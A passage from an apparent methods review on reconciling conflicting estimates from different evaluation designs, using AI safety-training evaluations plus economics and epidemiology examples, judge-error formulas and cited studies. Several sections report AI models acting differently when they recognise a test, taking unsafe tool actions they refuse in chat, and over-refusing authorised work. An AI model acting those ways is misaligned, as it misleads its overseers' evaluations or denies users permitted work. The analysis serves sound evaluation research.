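An analyst who trusts one design more can use a narrower class of priors. In the favoured-design version, the analyst states that one design is at least r times as likely to be valid as each of the others. With two designs, if design 1 is the favoured one, the headline is

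a = (pY₁/σ₁² + (1 − p)Y₂/σ₂²) / (p/σ₁² + (1 − p)/σ₂²),

where p is the larger of r/(r + 1) and σ₁/(σ₁ + σ₂). As r grows, the headline approaches the favoured design's estimate.

Another version starts from a baseline prior and allows for it to be partly wrong. The analyst chooses a number ε between 0 and 1 and minimises (1 − ε) times the risk under the baseline plus ε times the worst-case risk under any prior. With equal baseline probabilities and ε = 0, this gives the precision-weighted average. This justification for precision weighting does not require both designs to be valid, but it does require equal probabilities and errors counted in standard errors. For A and B, the headline figure moves from −7.6 at ε = 0 to −7.53 at ε = 0.1, and is −7.33 when ε is a third or more.

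| What the analyst assumes | Headline | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Any probabilities are possible | −7.33 | 2.2 |
| A and B are equally likely | −7.60 | 2.1 |
| A is at least 2 times as likely as B | −7.78 | 1.8 |
| A is at least 10 times as likely as B | −7.95 | 1.0 |
| B is at least 2 times as likely as A | −7.33 | 2.2 |
| B is at least 10 times as likely as A | −6.57 | 1.7 |

For these narrower classes, the cost is the square root of the risk minus 1, and it no longer shows when the intervals meet. The cost falls here because the analyst has given less probability to one of the designs, so the fall does not mean that the designs agree better.

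Vilfort suggests increasing r to find where the headline changes sign or crosses a threshold that matters for policy. On agentic tasks, the developer would have to consider B at least 8 times as likely as A before the headline showed that the training did harm. Much of this apparently strong support for the training comes from A's smaller standard error. With ordinary squared error, the headline would change sign once B was twice as likely as A.

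### Courtroom broadcasts and unemployment benefits

In 2016, China's Supreme People's Court required courts to broadcast trials live online. Chen, Chen and Yang (2025), in *Women in the Courtroom*, used about 6 million civil judgments to study whether this reform narrowed the gap between female and male plaintiffs' chances of winning. Their main design compares how the gap changed in courts that broadcast more or fewer of their cases. The other design uses an instrument that predicts a court's broadcasting from its mix of case types before the reform and from how much nearby courts were broadcasting.

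The main estimate is 0.0394 (standard error 0.00255), and the instrument's estimate is 0.0726 (standard error 0.00599). Broadcasting an extra 10% of cases therefore narrows the gap by 0.39 percentage points on the first estimate and 0.73 on the second. Chen and colleagues describe the results as "remarkably consistent" across the two designs, which is fair for the direction of the effect. But the designs disagree on its size, since the headline figure Vilfort calculates, 0.0493, has a cost of 3.89, nearly twice the benchmark.

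The cost drops to 1.66 if the main design is at least 10 times as likely to be valid as the instrument. Vilfort considers this assumption reasonable if the instrument is mainly a check on the main design. The headline is then 0.0400, almost the same as the main estimate, and the analyst has given the instrument at most a 9% chance of being right. The analyst could equally well publish the main estimate and explain why the instrument deserves so little weight.

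Ganong, Greig and colleagues (2022), in *Spending and Job-Finding Impacts of Expanded Unemployment Benefits*, studied how US households used extra unemployment benefits during the COVID-19 pandemic. Six designs estimated the share of an extra dollar spent in the first month at between 0.27 and 0.42. The headline figure is 0.345, with a risk of 57 and a cost of 7.5. It depends only on the lowest and highest estimates. Both are very precise, so the 15-cent gap between them is many standard errors wide.

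All six designs indicate that people spent a large share of the money quickly, and Vilfort considers this much better supported than any exact figure. But the six may have measured different things. The design that gave 0.42 compared households whose benefits came promptly with households whose payments were delayed, in the uncertain first months of the pandemic. The others looked at later changes in a supplement to the benefits. If spending habits changed between these periods, several of the estimates could be right for their own period, and a headline figure would be a compromise between answers to different questions. Vilfort leaves it to the researcher to judge whether the designs measured the same thing. The cost can't show this, because it is high in either case.

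When designs agree, the choice of average makes little difference. For the effect of a year in prison on cumulative earnings, one design in North Carolina gave a loss of $2,675 (standard error $782) and another in Ohio gave a loss of $3,881 (standard error $1,576). The published precision-weighted average was a loss of $2,914. Vilfort's headline figure is $3,075, and its cost is only about 0.5 standard errors.

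### One outlying design

With more than two designs and no restriction on the prior, the headline depends only on the pair whose estimates differ most relative to the sum of their standard errors, so near-copies of a design have little influence on it. If nine variants of A all gave −8 with a standard error of 0.3, the precision-weighted average would move from −7.6 to −7.95, but the headline would stay at −7.33.

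One bad design can dominate the compromise figure, as it can the range. Adding the badly built setup C, with its estimate of +3 and standard error of 2, moves the figure to −6.6 and raises the cost to 4.8. A and C alone now determine the result. Vilfort acknowledges this sensitivity, which arises because the method allows near certainty that any given design is the valid one. An analyst who finds that unreasonable for C can restrict the probability that C is valid, but has to defend the restriction.

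### What happens with more data

If both teams ran a hundred times as many tasks and got the same estimates, the headline would still be −7.33. It would be wrong by about 0.67 points if A is valid and 1.33 points if B is. Vilfort proves more generally that when the designs' estimands differ, the headline converges to a fixed compromise that need not equal the target effect. An ordinary confidence interval around the headline would shrink towards that compromise and could exclude every value that the designs support.

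The compromise also depends on how much testing each team did. If B had run 16 times as many tasks, its standard error would have been 0.15 and the headline figure would have been −6.67, even though the relevance of its tasks to deployment would not have changed.

Vilfort replies that the reported risk grows as data accumulate, which makes the conflict more visible. With a hundred times as many runs, the cost for A and B would rise from 2.2 to 22 and the risk from 6 to nearly 500. A precision-weighted average doesn't show the conflict, since its standard error would just fall from 0.27 to 0.027. This is a good reply as long as the cost is reported with the headline figure. If a summary or a press release quotes only −7.33, readers can't tell that neither setup supports it.

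The warning is also weakest when data are scarce. With a quarter as many runs and the same estimates, the cost would be 1.1, well below the benchmark, even though the estimates would still be 2 points apart. A developer who reports a headline figure should therefore give the separate estimates and their standard errors as well as the cost, so that readers can tell whether the designs agree or are too imprecise to show a disagreement.

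## Whether agreement between designs is evidence that they are right

Agreement between designs, including a low reconciliation cost, is reassuring only if wrong designs would tend to disagree. Statisticians differ on how far to rely on that assumption. García Meixide and Ríos Insua stress that comparing designs cannot expose an error they all share. Epidemiologists who practise triangulation, checking a causal claim with several dissimilar methods, argue that well-chosen methods are unlikely to share an error.

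### Why a common bias is invisible

Let θ be the target effect, ψ_A and ψ_B the estimands of the two setups, and b_A and b_B their biases, meaning the whole difference between each estimand and θ. Then

ψ_A − ψ_B = (θ + b_A) − (θ + b_B) = b_A − b_B.

Subtracting one design's estimand from another's cancels the target effect and leaves only the difference between their biases. Adding the same number to both biases doesn't change that difference. With more designs, the same is true of any weighted sum of the estimands whose weights add up to zero, and every comparison between designs is a sum of this kind.

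In the table below, each row adds 5 points to both biases in the row above.

| Bias of A | Bias of B | Effect in deployment | A's estimand | B's estimand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −3 | −3 | −8 | −6 |
| 0 | +2 | −8 | −8 | −6 |
| +5 | +7 | −13 | −8 | −6 |

The developer would see the same two reports in all three cases, although the training works more than four times as well in the last as in the first. More runs would make the estimates of −8 and −6 more precise, but wouldn't help the developer tell which case is the true one. If both setups had given exactly −8, the developer could conclude that their biases were equal, but not that they were zero.

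The developer needs information from outside the comparison to learn about the part of the bias that the designs share. García Meixide and Ríos Insua suggest an independent measurement or a credible experiment. Knowing that two designs are biased in opposite directions also helps, because the effect must then lie between their estimands.

### Testing whether designs agree

To test whether two designs have the same estimand, an analyst squares the gap between the estimates and divides by the variance of the gap. For A and B, this gives 2²/(0.3² + 0.6²), or 8.9. If the estimands were equal, a value above 3.84 would occur only 5% of the time. For J designs, the joint test uses

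W = (Cψ̂)ᵀ (CVCᵀ)⁻¹ (Cψ̂),

where ψ̂ is the list of estimates, V is the matrix of their variances and covariances, and C has J − 1 rows that each describe a different comparison. In large samples, W follows a chi-squared distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom if all the estimands are equal.

A large W shows that at least one design is not valid for the shared target, but not which one. The value of 8.9 fits all three rows of the table, and A is right in only one of them. The voting methods described earlier can identify designs that are likely to be wrong, but only by assuming that wrong designs seldom agree. W can also be large when every design correctly measures what its builders intended, if the designs measure different effects. A and B use different tasks, so the training could work better on A's.

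The covariances in V matter because designs often use the same data. Suppose a team scores one set of transcripts with two different scorers and gets effects of −8 and −7.4, each with a standard error of 0.6. The 95% intervals, −9.2 to −6.8 and −8.6 to −6.2, overlap for most of their length. If the two estimates have a correlation of 0.95, however, the standard error of the gap is

√(0.6² + 0.6² − 2 × 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.6) ≈ 0.19.

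The gap of 0.6 is then more than three standard errors, so the two scorers measure different things. An analyst who treated the estimates as independent would calculate a standard error of 0.85 and find no conflict.

Correlation between the estimates can also make their agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. If the sample happens to contain unusually many tasks on which training works well, both estimates will be too favourable. The gap between them will usually stay within about 0.4 points of its expected size, even if chance has moved both by a full point. The team can allow for this by repeatedly resampling the transcripts and recalculating both estimates to see how they move together.

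### The case for triangulation

*Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology* (Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith, 2017) sets out conditions under which agreement between approaches should increase confidence. The approaches must address the same causal question, and their main sources of bias should be different and unrelated. Researchers should also name each approach's main biases, state their expected direction where possible, and allow for differences in when and for how long people were exposed.

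The argument for treating agreement as evidence is that designs with unrelated faults would rarely reach the same wrong answer. Its strength depends on whether the faults are in fact unrelated, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose each of two designs has a 50% chance of being right, and a wrong one is equally likely to give any of 20 wrong answers. If the faults are unrelated, both designs are right 25% of the time and both give the same wrong answer 1.25% of the time, so agreement raises the probability that they are right from 50% to 95%. If instead the designs can go wrong only through a single shared fault, they always agree, and the probability stays at 50%. If there is a 20% chance that the designs share their only fault, agreement raises the probability to only 73%.

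Lawlor and colleagues give systolic blood pressure and coronary heart disease as an example. Ference and colleagues had compared long-term observational studies, randomised trials of blood pressure drugs, and a study that used genetic variants as instruments. All three approaches found that lower blood pressure reduces the risk of heart disease. Hidden differences in lifestyle might bias the observational studies but would hardly affect the trials or the genetic study, so the agreement is good evidence that the direction of the effect is right.

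The estimated reduction was largest in the genetic study and smallest in the trials, although Lawlor and colleagues expected the main biases to exaggerate the benefit in the trials and the observational studies. They attribute the difference to duration, since the trials lasted 4.6 years on average and the observational studies 13.2, while genes act over a lifetime. This explanation is plausible, but three estimates are too few to test it well.

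Methods that look different can still share a fault. To study how LDL cholesterol affects heart disease, researchers might use a trial of statins and a study of variants in the gene for the enzyme that statins block. If blocking that enzyme also affects the heart by some route other than LDL cholesterol, both studies will be wrong about cholesterol for the same reason. Lawlor and colleagues would not count these as separate approaches. The fault can also lie in the data. *Triangulation in biomedical research* (2025), a commentary, gives the example of a data source that misclassifies the outcome and so biases several methods in the same direction.

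### Whether a stable estimate is more credible

Some statisticians also treat an estimate that barely changes across many adjustment sets as evidence that it is unconfounded. Loh and Vansteelandt (2021), in *Sensitivity Analysis for Unmeasured Confounding via Effect Extrapolation*, imagine an analyst who receives data from a randomised trial of an AIDS treatment without being told that it was randomised. The estimated effect stays about the same whichever patient characteristics the analyst adjusts for. The more characteristics the analyst can adjust for without the estimate moving, the more reasonable it becomes to think that nothing is confounding it.

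In Loh and Vansteelandt's procedure, the analyst starts with all the recorded covariates and removes them one at a time, each time dropping the one that changes the estimate least. The analyst then fits a smooth curve to the resulting estimates to predict how the estimate would change after adjusting for further, unrecorded confounders. Loh and Vansteelandt applied this to 2,707 critically ill patients, some of whom received a heart catheter soon after admission. With all 72 covariates, the catheter appeared to raise the risk of death within 180 days by 7 percentage points. After allowing for one more confounder, 4% of the predicted effects were negative, and after nine more, 8% were.

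The method assumes that every confounder had some chance of being recorded, so the recorded ones can serve as a guide to the rest. If that assumption is false, a stable estimate can be badly wrong. In the first filter example, the filter reduced harm by 2 percentage points but appeared to increase it by 2.2 because staff tended to apply it to accounts that did hazardous work. Suppose the records omit the type of work but include each account's region, size and age, none of which is related to the type of work. The estimate will still be +2.2 whichever combination of the three the analyst adjusts for.

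In the earlier paper *Confounder selection strategies targeting stable treatment effect estimators*, Loh and Vansteelandt (2020) used stability for a more modest purpose. They assumed that the recorded covariates were sufficient to control for confounding and looked for the smallest subset that gave a stable estimate. This helps an analyst avoid unnecessary adjustment, but it can't show whether there is hidden confounding, because it assumes there is none.

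Triangulation and the argument from stability therefore both require that the designs would go wrong for different reasons. Lawlor and colleagues think that applying several adjustment methods to one dataset does not meet this condition. All the methods are affected by the same unrecorded confounders and measurement errors, so an answer they share is likely to be confounded.

### Job training

Researchers can check whether agreement is a good guide by comparing observational estimates with a randomised experiment. Robert LaLonde did this in 1986 with the job-training programme mentioned earlier. *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods* (Imbens and Xu, 2024) describes his study and reanalyses its data. LaLonde kept the trainees but replaced the randomised control group with people from two national surveys, then tried seven regression methods on six versions of the comparison group.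 All seven methods gave a gain in men's yearly earnings near $886 on the experimental data, but their estimates on the survey data varied widely and were often large losses.

In that case, the disagreement between estimates was a sign of a real problem. Imbens and Xu examined what happens when better methods remove such disagreement. They used a widely studied subset of the men, trimmed the data so that the trainees and the comparison group had similar characteristics, and applied about ten estimation methods, most of them modern. With comparison men from the Current Population Survey, the estimates clustered around the experimental figure for the trimmed group, a gain of $1,911. With men from the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, the estimates also moved closer together, but all were losses, while the experiment showed a gain of $306. The standard errors were too large to establish that these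 estimates differed from the experimental result. In LaLonde's original sample of men, most methods again gave similar estimates, but most of those estimates were losses, while the experiment showed a gain.

All the methods adjusted for the same ten covariates, so their agreement is less surprising than it looks. Once the groups overlap well, the methods estimate nearly the same quantity, even if those covariates do not remove all the confounding. Their agreement shows that the choice of method matters little, but it does not test ignorability, the assumption that the covariates are enough to remove confounding.

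Imbens and Xu learned more from a placebo test, which works like the pre-season check on influenza vaccination. They estimated the programme's "effect" on earnings in 1975, before the training began. Any result other than zero is bias, so the test can reveal bias that all the methods share. The experimental estimates were close to zero, but every method applied to the survey data gave a large, statistically significant loss. This was true even for the survey that had reproduced the experimental result for later earnings, so that match may have been partly luck. In a study of Massachusetts lottery players, by contrast, the prize had no apparent effect on earnings before the win, which supports the study's estimates for the years afterwards.

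### Advertising experiments

The job-training data come from one programme. In *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (2018), Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues studied 15 Facebook advertising campaigns, each with a randomised control group that could not see the advertisement. They estimated each campaign's lift, the percentage by which seeing the advertisement increased an outcome such as purchases. They then tried to recover the lift without the control group, by comparing people who saw the advertisement with people who were eligible to see it but did not.

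They used five adjustment methods, each with four increasingly large sets of covariates. The smallest set described users' profiles. The larger ones added census data, then users' activity on Facebook, and finally a score that summarised thousands of behavioural variables. The table shows the lift in purchases for the four campaigns that the paper discusses individually.

| Campaign | Unadjusted lift | Range of 20 adjusted estimates | Experimental lift (95% interval) |
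|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 126% | −14% to −6% | 2.4% (0.4% to 5%) |
| 1 | 217% | 49% to 109% | 30% (16% to 46%) |
| 4 | 316% | 37% to 145% | 73% (49% to 103%) |
| 9 | 4,074% | 1,306% to 2,319% | 2.4% (−0.1% to 5%) |

For campaign 15, all 20 estimates fall within 8 points of one another and have the wrong sign. Adding covariates moved most methods' estimates further from the experimental result, so extrapolating the trend would probably have increased the error. For campaign 4, the highest estimate is almost four times the lowest, but the experimental result lies between them.

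Close agreement does not seem to be a better guide in the other campaigns. For each of the 14 campaigns that measured purchases, the paper's summary gives 12 adjusted estimates, from three of the methods. The range of these estimates contains the experimental lift in none of the five campaigns where they are closest together, and in five of the other nine. A narrow range is more likely to miss, but four of the five narrow ranges miss by more than their own width. For campaign 12, for example, the estimates run from 81% to 112%, and the experimental lift is 1.2%.

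The estimates share a fault because Facebook shows advertisements to people it expects to respond, using more information than the researchers had. For campaign 9, Gordon and colleagues calculated that a missing variable would need 5 to 10 times the explanatory power of all their covariates to account for the error. The recorded covariates were a poor guide to the missing ones, although the argument from stability requires them to be a good guide.

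*Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022), a larger study with much richer data, analysed 663 Facebook experiments with more than 5,000 pieces of information about each user. It compared a method that groups users by their predicted chance of seeing the advertisement with double machine learning, which also predicts what each user will do.

| Outcome | Median lift, experiments | Median lift, double machine learning | Median lift, grouping method |
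|---|---|---|---|
| Early step, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle step, such as adding to a basket | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late step, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

Both methods usually overstated the lift, so an average of the two would often have been less accurate than double machine learning alone. For some campaigns, the estimates were too low. Gordon and colleagues blame the data more than the methods, because Facebook does not store all the details of the auctions that decide who sees each advertisement.

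In these benchmark studies, adjusted estimates did not reliably match the experimental result even when they agreed with each other. This is strong evidence against treating a stable estimate as valid when the adjustment sets all come from the same records. It does not refute triangulation, because every estimate for a given campaign or sample relied on the same kind of records and assumed that those records captured all the important confounders.

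### Recording which assumptions designs share

García Meixide and Ríos Insua suggest recording which assumptions each analysis shares with the others. Suppose the developer has setup A, a version of A with reworded prompts, setup B, and a trial release that randomly gives users either the old or the new model. A table might look like this, with "yes" where a design relies on the assumption.

| Assumption | A | A, reworded | B | Trial release |
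|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's tasks resemble real use | yes | yes | | |
| B's tasks resemble real use | | | yes | |
| The model's first reply shows whether it does harm | yes | yes | | |
| The model behaves normally if it recognises a test | yes | yes | yes | |
| The logs capture harmful actions by real users' models | | | | yes |
| The trial's users resemble later users | | | | yes |
| The definition of harm covers what matters | yes | yes | yes | yes |

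The first two designs have identical columns. If both give −8, the developer learns that the wording of the prompts matters little, but learns nothing about the other assumptions. If B also gave −8, that would be evidence against a large error from reading only the first reply, since B does not depend on it. It would not rule out evaluation awareness, which could affect both setups in the same way. Agreement with the trial release would be evidence against evaluation awareness too, but if the definition of harm leaves out something important, all four designs will miss it.

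Each row needs to name a specific failure. "The tasks are realistic" would be too vague, because A's and B's tasks might be unrealistic for unrelated reasons, or for the same reason if both teams adapted them from one benchmark. The table is most useful before testing begins. *A guide for planning triangulation studies to investigate complex causal questions* (2024) recommends choosing complementary approaches in advance, varying the method, the population or the measurements. A developer who can afford one more evaluation can look for the doubtful assumption that the most designs share and fund a design that doesn't rely on it.

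## How much evaluation setups change the measured effect of safety interventions

A table of shared assumptions shows which faults two setups could have in common, but not how large such faults tend to be. Recent experiments give some idea of their size, but most of them change part of the setup and measure the change in one model's score, not the change in an intervention's effect. For example, if a stricter scorer adds 10 points to a model's harm rate both before and after safety training, the measured effect stays the same, but if it adds them only before training, the training appears to remove 10 more points of harm.

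### The wording of the judge's instructions

Many safety benchmarks use a second language model, the judge, to label each response harmful or harmless. In *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, Zhang (2026) tested how much the judge's instructions matter. Six models answered the 400 harmful requests in HarmBench, a widely used benchmark, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same answers under 12 prompts. All 12 used the same definition of harm. They differed in whether the judge had to assess each claim in an answer separately or give one overall verdict, and in whether they described the judge as a safety expert. Zhang wrote three wordings of each of the four combinations.

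The judge classified 13.3% of DeepSeek V3's answers as harmful under one prompt and 37.5% under another, while GPT-4.1's rate stayed between 3.2% and 5.2%. For the average model, the highest and lowest rates differed by 13.4 percentage points across all 12 prompts and by 10.8 points within the most variable set of three wordings, so phrasing mattered more than the design of the prompt.

Zhang measured scores and not the effect of an intervention, but the gap between two models can stand in for an effect. The published rates give these ranges:

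| Models compared | First model's rate | Second model's rate | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1 | 13.3% to 37.5% | 3.2% to 5.2% | 10.1 to 32.3 |
| GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 7.9% to 26.6% | 4.8% to 21.9% | −1.8 to 7.2 |

A strict prompt raised the rates for both GLM-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 by at least 17 points. Because both rates rose, the gap between them changed by only 9 points, but that was enough to change which model looked safer. GPT-4.1's rate hardly changed, so the gap between it and DeepSeek V3 changed by almost as much as DeepSeek V3's rate did.

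The measured effect of safety training may well depend on how strict the judge is. An untrained model gives many answers that are only arguably harmful, and a strict judge flags far more of them than a lenient one. A trained model mostly refuses, and judges probably rarely disagree about refusals. Switching judges would then change the estimated effect almost as much as it changes the untrained model's score.

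The effect of the judge's wording depends on the subject of the request, though. Copyright requests make up a quarter of HarmBench, and the harmful rate on them varied by 39.6 points across the judge prompts, while no other category varied by more than 5.4 points. A developer who trains a model to refuse help with cybercrime therefore has less reason to worry about the judge's wording than the figures for DeepSeek V3 suggest. Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment cannot show which prompt is most accurate.

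### How judge errors turn into false effects

A judge's sensitivity, se, is the share of harmful responses that it flags. Its specificity, sp, is the share of harmless responses that it passes. If θ is the true harm rate, the judged rate p is

p = se·θ + (1 − sp)(1 − θ) = (se + sp − 1)θ + (1 − sp).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) applies this classic formula to language-model judges. Suppose the judge has the same error rates before training (0) and after it (1). Subtracting one judged rate from the other removes the constant 1 − sp, a step that *Beyond survivorship bias* (2026) also uses to compare two samples in drug discovery. This leaves

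p₁ − p₀ = (se + sp − 1)(θ₁ − θ₀).

If a judge has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9, the multiplier is 0.7. Training that cuts harm from 30% to 20% then appears to cut it from 31% to 24%, or by 7 points instead of 10. A second team with the same model, tasks and training but a better judge, whose multiplier is 0.9, would report a cut of 9 points.

If the judge's error rates change with training, the measured harm rate can change even when the true rate does not. Suppose the true harm rate is 30% throughout and specificity stays at 0.9, but sensitivity falls from 0.8 to 0.5. The judged rate is 0.8 × 30 + 0.1 × 70 = 31% before training and 0.5 × 30 + 0.1 × 70 = 22% after it, an apparent drop of 9 percentage points.

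In general,

p₁ − p₀ = (se₀ + sp₀ − 1)(θ₁ − θ₀) + θ₁(se₁ − se₀) − (1 − θ₁)(sp₁ − sp₀).

The first term is the true effect, shrunk as before. The other two are false effects, one from a change in sensitivity, which scales with the share of harmful responses, and one from a change in specificity, which scales with the share of harmless ones. Specificity therefore matters most when harm is rare. If the true rate stays at 2% and specificity falls from 0.99 to 0.97, the judged rate rises by about 2 percentage points, as much as the true rate itself. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) likewise finds that false positives dominate the error in a single measured rate when violations are rare.

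Training could change a judge's error rates because it changes how a model writes. Like setup A's scorer, a judge may miss harmful help that follows a polite refusal, and it may mistake a refusal that explains a danger at length for a harmful answer. Zhang's figures show that, under at least one of two prompts, a judge erred at different rates on two models' answers. With one prompt, the judge gave Kimi K2.5 and GPT-4.1 the same harmful rate, 3.9%. With the other, it gave them 17.5% and 5.2%. If the judge had the same error rates for both models under each prompt, equal judged rates under the first would mean equal true rates, and the second would have to give equal judged rates too.

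Evaluators can correct for judge errors by having people label some of the responses, estimating se and sp from those labels, and solving the formula for θ. This gives the Rogan–Gladen estimator, (p + sp − 1)/(se + sp − 1). *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that evaluators can reuse one set of error rates for several models only if the judge performs equally well on all of them. It also warns that the correction becomes unstable when se + sp − 1 is small.

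A correction with the wrong error rates can make the problem worse. In the example with no true effect, an evaluator who estimated se and sp on the untrained model and used them for both versions would get 30% before training and 17% after it, so the false improvement would grow from 9 points to 13. The evaluator needs human labels for a representative sample of responses from each version. As *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content* points out, a convenient sample gives misleading error rates if high-risk material is harder for the judge to label.

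*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge used commercially to check agents that handle transactions. It caught only about a fifth of failure patterns, so a report of no failures from such a judge is weak evidence of the true rate. Suppose agents fail in 5% of conversations and the judge can recognise only a fifth of those failures. A fix that removed only the failures it recognises would lower the judged rate from 1% to zero, but the true rate only from 5% to 4%.

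### Prompts and languages

A few researchers have varied the setup while comparing a model with and without an intervention, so their results measure the intervention's effect. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, looked for any change in behaviour after several interventions, none of which was safety training. One language model described how the altered model's responses differed from the original's on a group of related prompts. Another then tried to use that description to tell which of the two models had written new responses. The table shows the share of descriptions that passed this test for two of the interventions.

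| Source of prompts | Training on another model's reasoning | Editing the model's knowledge |
|---|---|---|
| Statements about personality and views | 80% | 30% |
| Prompts that may elicit stereotypes | 51% | 75% |
| Questions about common misconceptions | 85% | 85% |

The reasoning training seems to change the model far more widely than the knowledge editing does on the first set of prompts, but far less widely on the second. These shares count detectable differences and don't measure their size. Still, an evaluator who used only one set of prompts could easily rank the two interventions in the wrong order.

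*Alignment as Iatrogenesis* (Fukui, 2026) makes the most striking claim about language. The study simulated groups of ten agents living in a residential facility, where events became more coercive over 15 turns. The intervention was an instruction of about 200 tokens (word pieces) in an agent's system prompt, the text a developer places before a conversation. It told the agent to refuse harmful or coercive demands and protect vulnerable people. The outcome was an index of "collective pathology" based on three measures, each put on a common scale. The index added the share of utterances containing private thoughts to the share with sexual content, then subtracted the share with protective language.

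In 150 runs with Llama 3.3 70B, giving the instruction to all ten agents instead of none lowered the index by 1.8 standard deviations in English and raised it by 0.8 in Japanese. Fukui then ran 1,174 simulations in 16 languages. The index fell in eight, including English, Russian and Turkish, and rose in the other eight, with the largest rises in Dutch, Italian and French.

The difference between the two groups of languages came only from private thoughts, which Fukui's software detected by searching for text in brackets or asterisks. The instruction's effect on sexual content and protective language did not differ significantly between the groups. Unless extra private thoughts count as harm, there is little reason to conclude that the effect reversed and the instruction made agents behave worse in Dutch or Japanese.

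The Japanese result also did not recur in GPT-4o-mini or Qwen3-Next-80B, which both showed small, non-significant falls in the index. But in this experiment of 80 runs, Fukui had required the instruction to increase protective language by more than a fifth, and it did not do so for either model in either language. In Japanese, GPT-4o-mini used about a quarter less protective language with the instruction than without it. The reversal might be specific to Llama, or the instruction might not have worked properly on the other models.

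In another of Fukui's experiments, the apparent effect depended heavily on the outcome measure. Agents received an extra instruction to address individuals by name. In Japanese, the instruction appeared to succeed on one measure, as the ratio of group words to references to individuals fell from about 310 to 1 to about 43 to 1. But 86% of protective speech still appealed to group harmony, compared with about 89% in the first study, and the pathology index did not fall.

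Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, give better evidence that language changes the effect of safety training. They compared four models with versions edited to remove refusals, in English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai. They measured the reduction in unsafe responses, which they call the safety gain. They also asked both versions harmless questions that a safety filter might wrongly block because they sound sensitive. What they call the safety cost is the share of these questions for which a judge found the edited version's answer more helpful.

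Side effects were larger in most other languages than in English, and gains were also smaller in many of them. The pattern depended on the model. Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 had fairly uniform gains across languages but larger side effects outside English. Qwen3 had small side effects in some languages because its safeguards often did not activate there. An English-only evaluation would miss these differences.

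The comparison is limited because a model edited to stop refusing differs from one that never had safety training. Yoon and colleagues therefore also repeated the training from scratch on matched models.

### When harmless results come from inability

A model can score well on safety because it cannot do what the task requires. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* by testing smartphone-operating agents on 700 moments from real phone sessions where the next action could cause harm. In one, the user has asked for a song and the screen offers a paid subscription. A safe agent asks before paying, and an unsafe one subscribes. A third might tap somewhere irrelevant, which avoids the charge but doesn't show good judgment.

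The table shows results for four of the eight agents on the 684 cases that Tang and colleagues could score automatically. The last column excludes actions that did nothing useful.

| Agent | Safe | Unsafe | Nothing useful | Safe share of relevant actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 88.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 62.0% | 10.4% | 27.6% | 85.7% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 66.7% |
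| GELab-Zero 4B | 10.5% | 41.5% | 48.0% | 20.2% |

AutoGLM avoided harm 90.5% of the time, slightly more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro, but it chose a safe action in only 19.0% of cases. A more capable version might do considerably more harm even if it chose safe actions just as often.

These scores are for different models, but one of the experiments shows how inability could distort an intervention's measured effect. On a subset of 200 cases, Tang and colleagues removed the screenshots, so the agents could not see the phone. The average rate of unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, while the rate of useless actions rose from 35.3% to 77.0%. An evaluation that measured only unsafe actions would show a reduction of about two-thirds, but the safe share of relevant actions barely changed, from about 80% to 82%. Safety training that damaged a model's ability to use a phone would produce much the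 same pattern.

An agent can also achieve a low harm rate by refusing too much. *AgentBoundary* (2026) tests agents on matched versions of the same workflow, separating how risky a task looks from whether the agent has permission to do it. GPT-5.5 blocked 99.5% of unauthorised actions that looked routine, but completed only 28.7% of authorised tasks that looked risky. A test made up entirely of unauthorised actions would produce only the first figure, so the developer would not learn how much useful work the agent failed to complete, even if the reduction in harm was real.

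### Chat and agentic tasks

Setups A and B disagreed most on agentic tasks, and several studies have found that models behave less safely when they have tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) used 2,304 prompts to compare what models refuse in text with what they do through tool calls. In the worst case, the mismatch affected 66% of the requests the model had refused in chat. The internal signal associated with refusal was weaker during tool selection in four of the five models. Restoring it prevented only a minority of unsafe calls in most of them, so the weaker signal does not fully explain the unsafe calls.

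Other studies give smaller and larger figures. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (2026) tested models that handle images as well as text on three benchmarks. On average, the rate at which they failed to refuse harmful requests was 5.7 percentage points higher with tools. For Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer without tools, the rate rose from 13.6% to 18.1%. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026), the violation rate rose from zero in chat to as much as 85% with tools. That comparison may exaggerate the difference, since a chatbot without tools has little opportunity to commit an operational violation.

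In all three studies, a model's score changed with the evaluation setup. Suppose a safety-trained model acts harmfully on 5% of chat tasks and 40% of agentic tasks. If the untrained model's rate was 60% on both, training lowered the rate by 55 percentage points on chat tasks but only 20 on agentic ones. If the untrained model's rates were 30% and 65%, training lowered both by 25 points. The trained model's scores are the same in either case, so they show that it acts harmfully more often on agentic tasks, but not that training helped less there.

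A very high violation rate after training limits how large the training's effect could have been. The rate cannot exceed 100%, so training that leaves it at 85% has lowered it by at most 15 percentage points under those conditions.

Whether a new model looks safer than its predecessor can depend on which of the developer's tests is used. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes tests of the Mythos version, which has fewer safeguards. Mythos 5.1 responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models. It did about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5, in longer conversations, and better in an automated audit of misaligned behaviour. The models differ in more than their safety training, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of one intervention.

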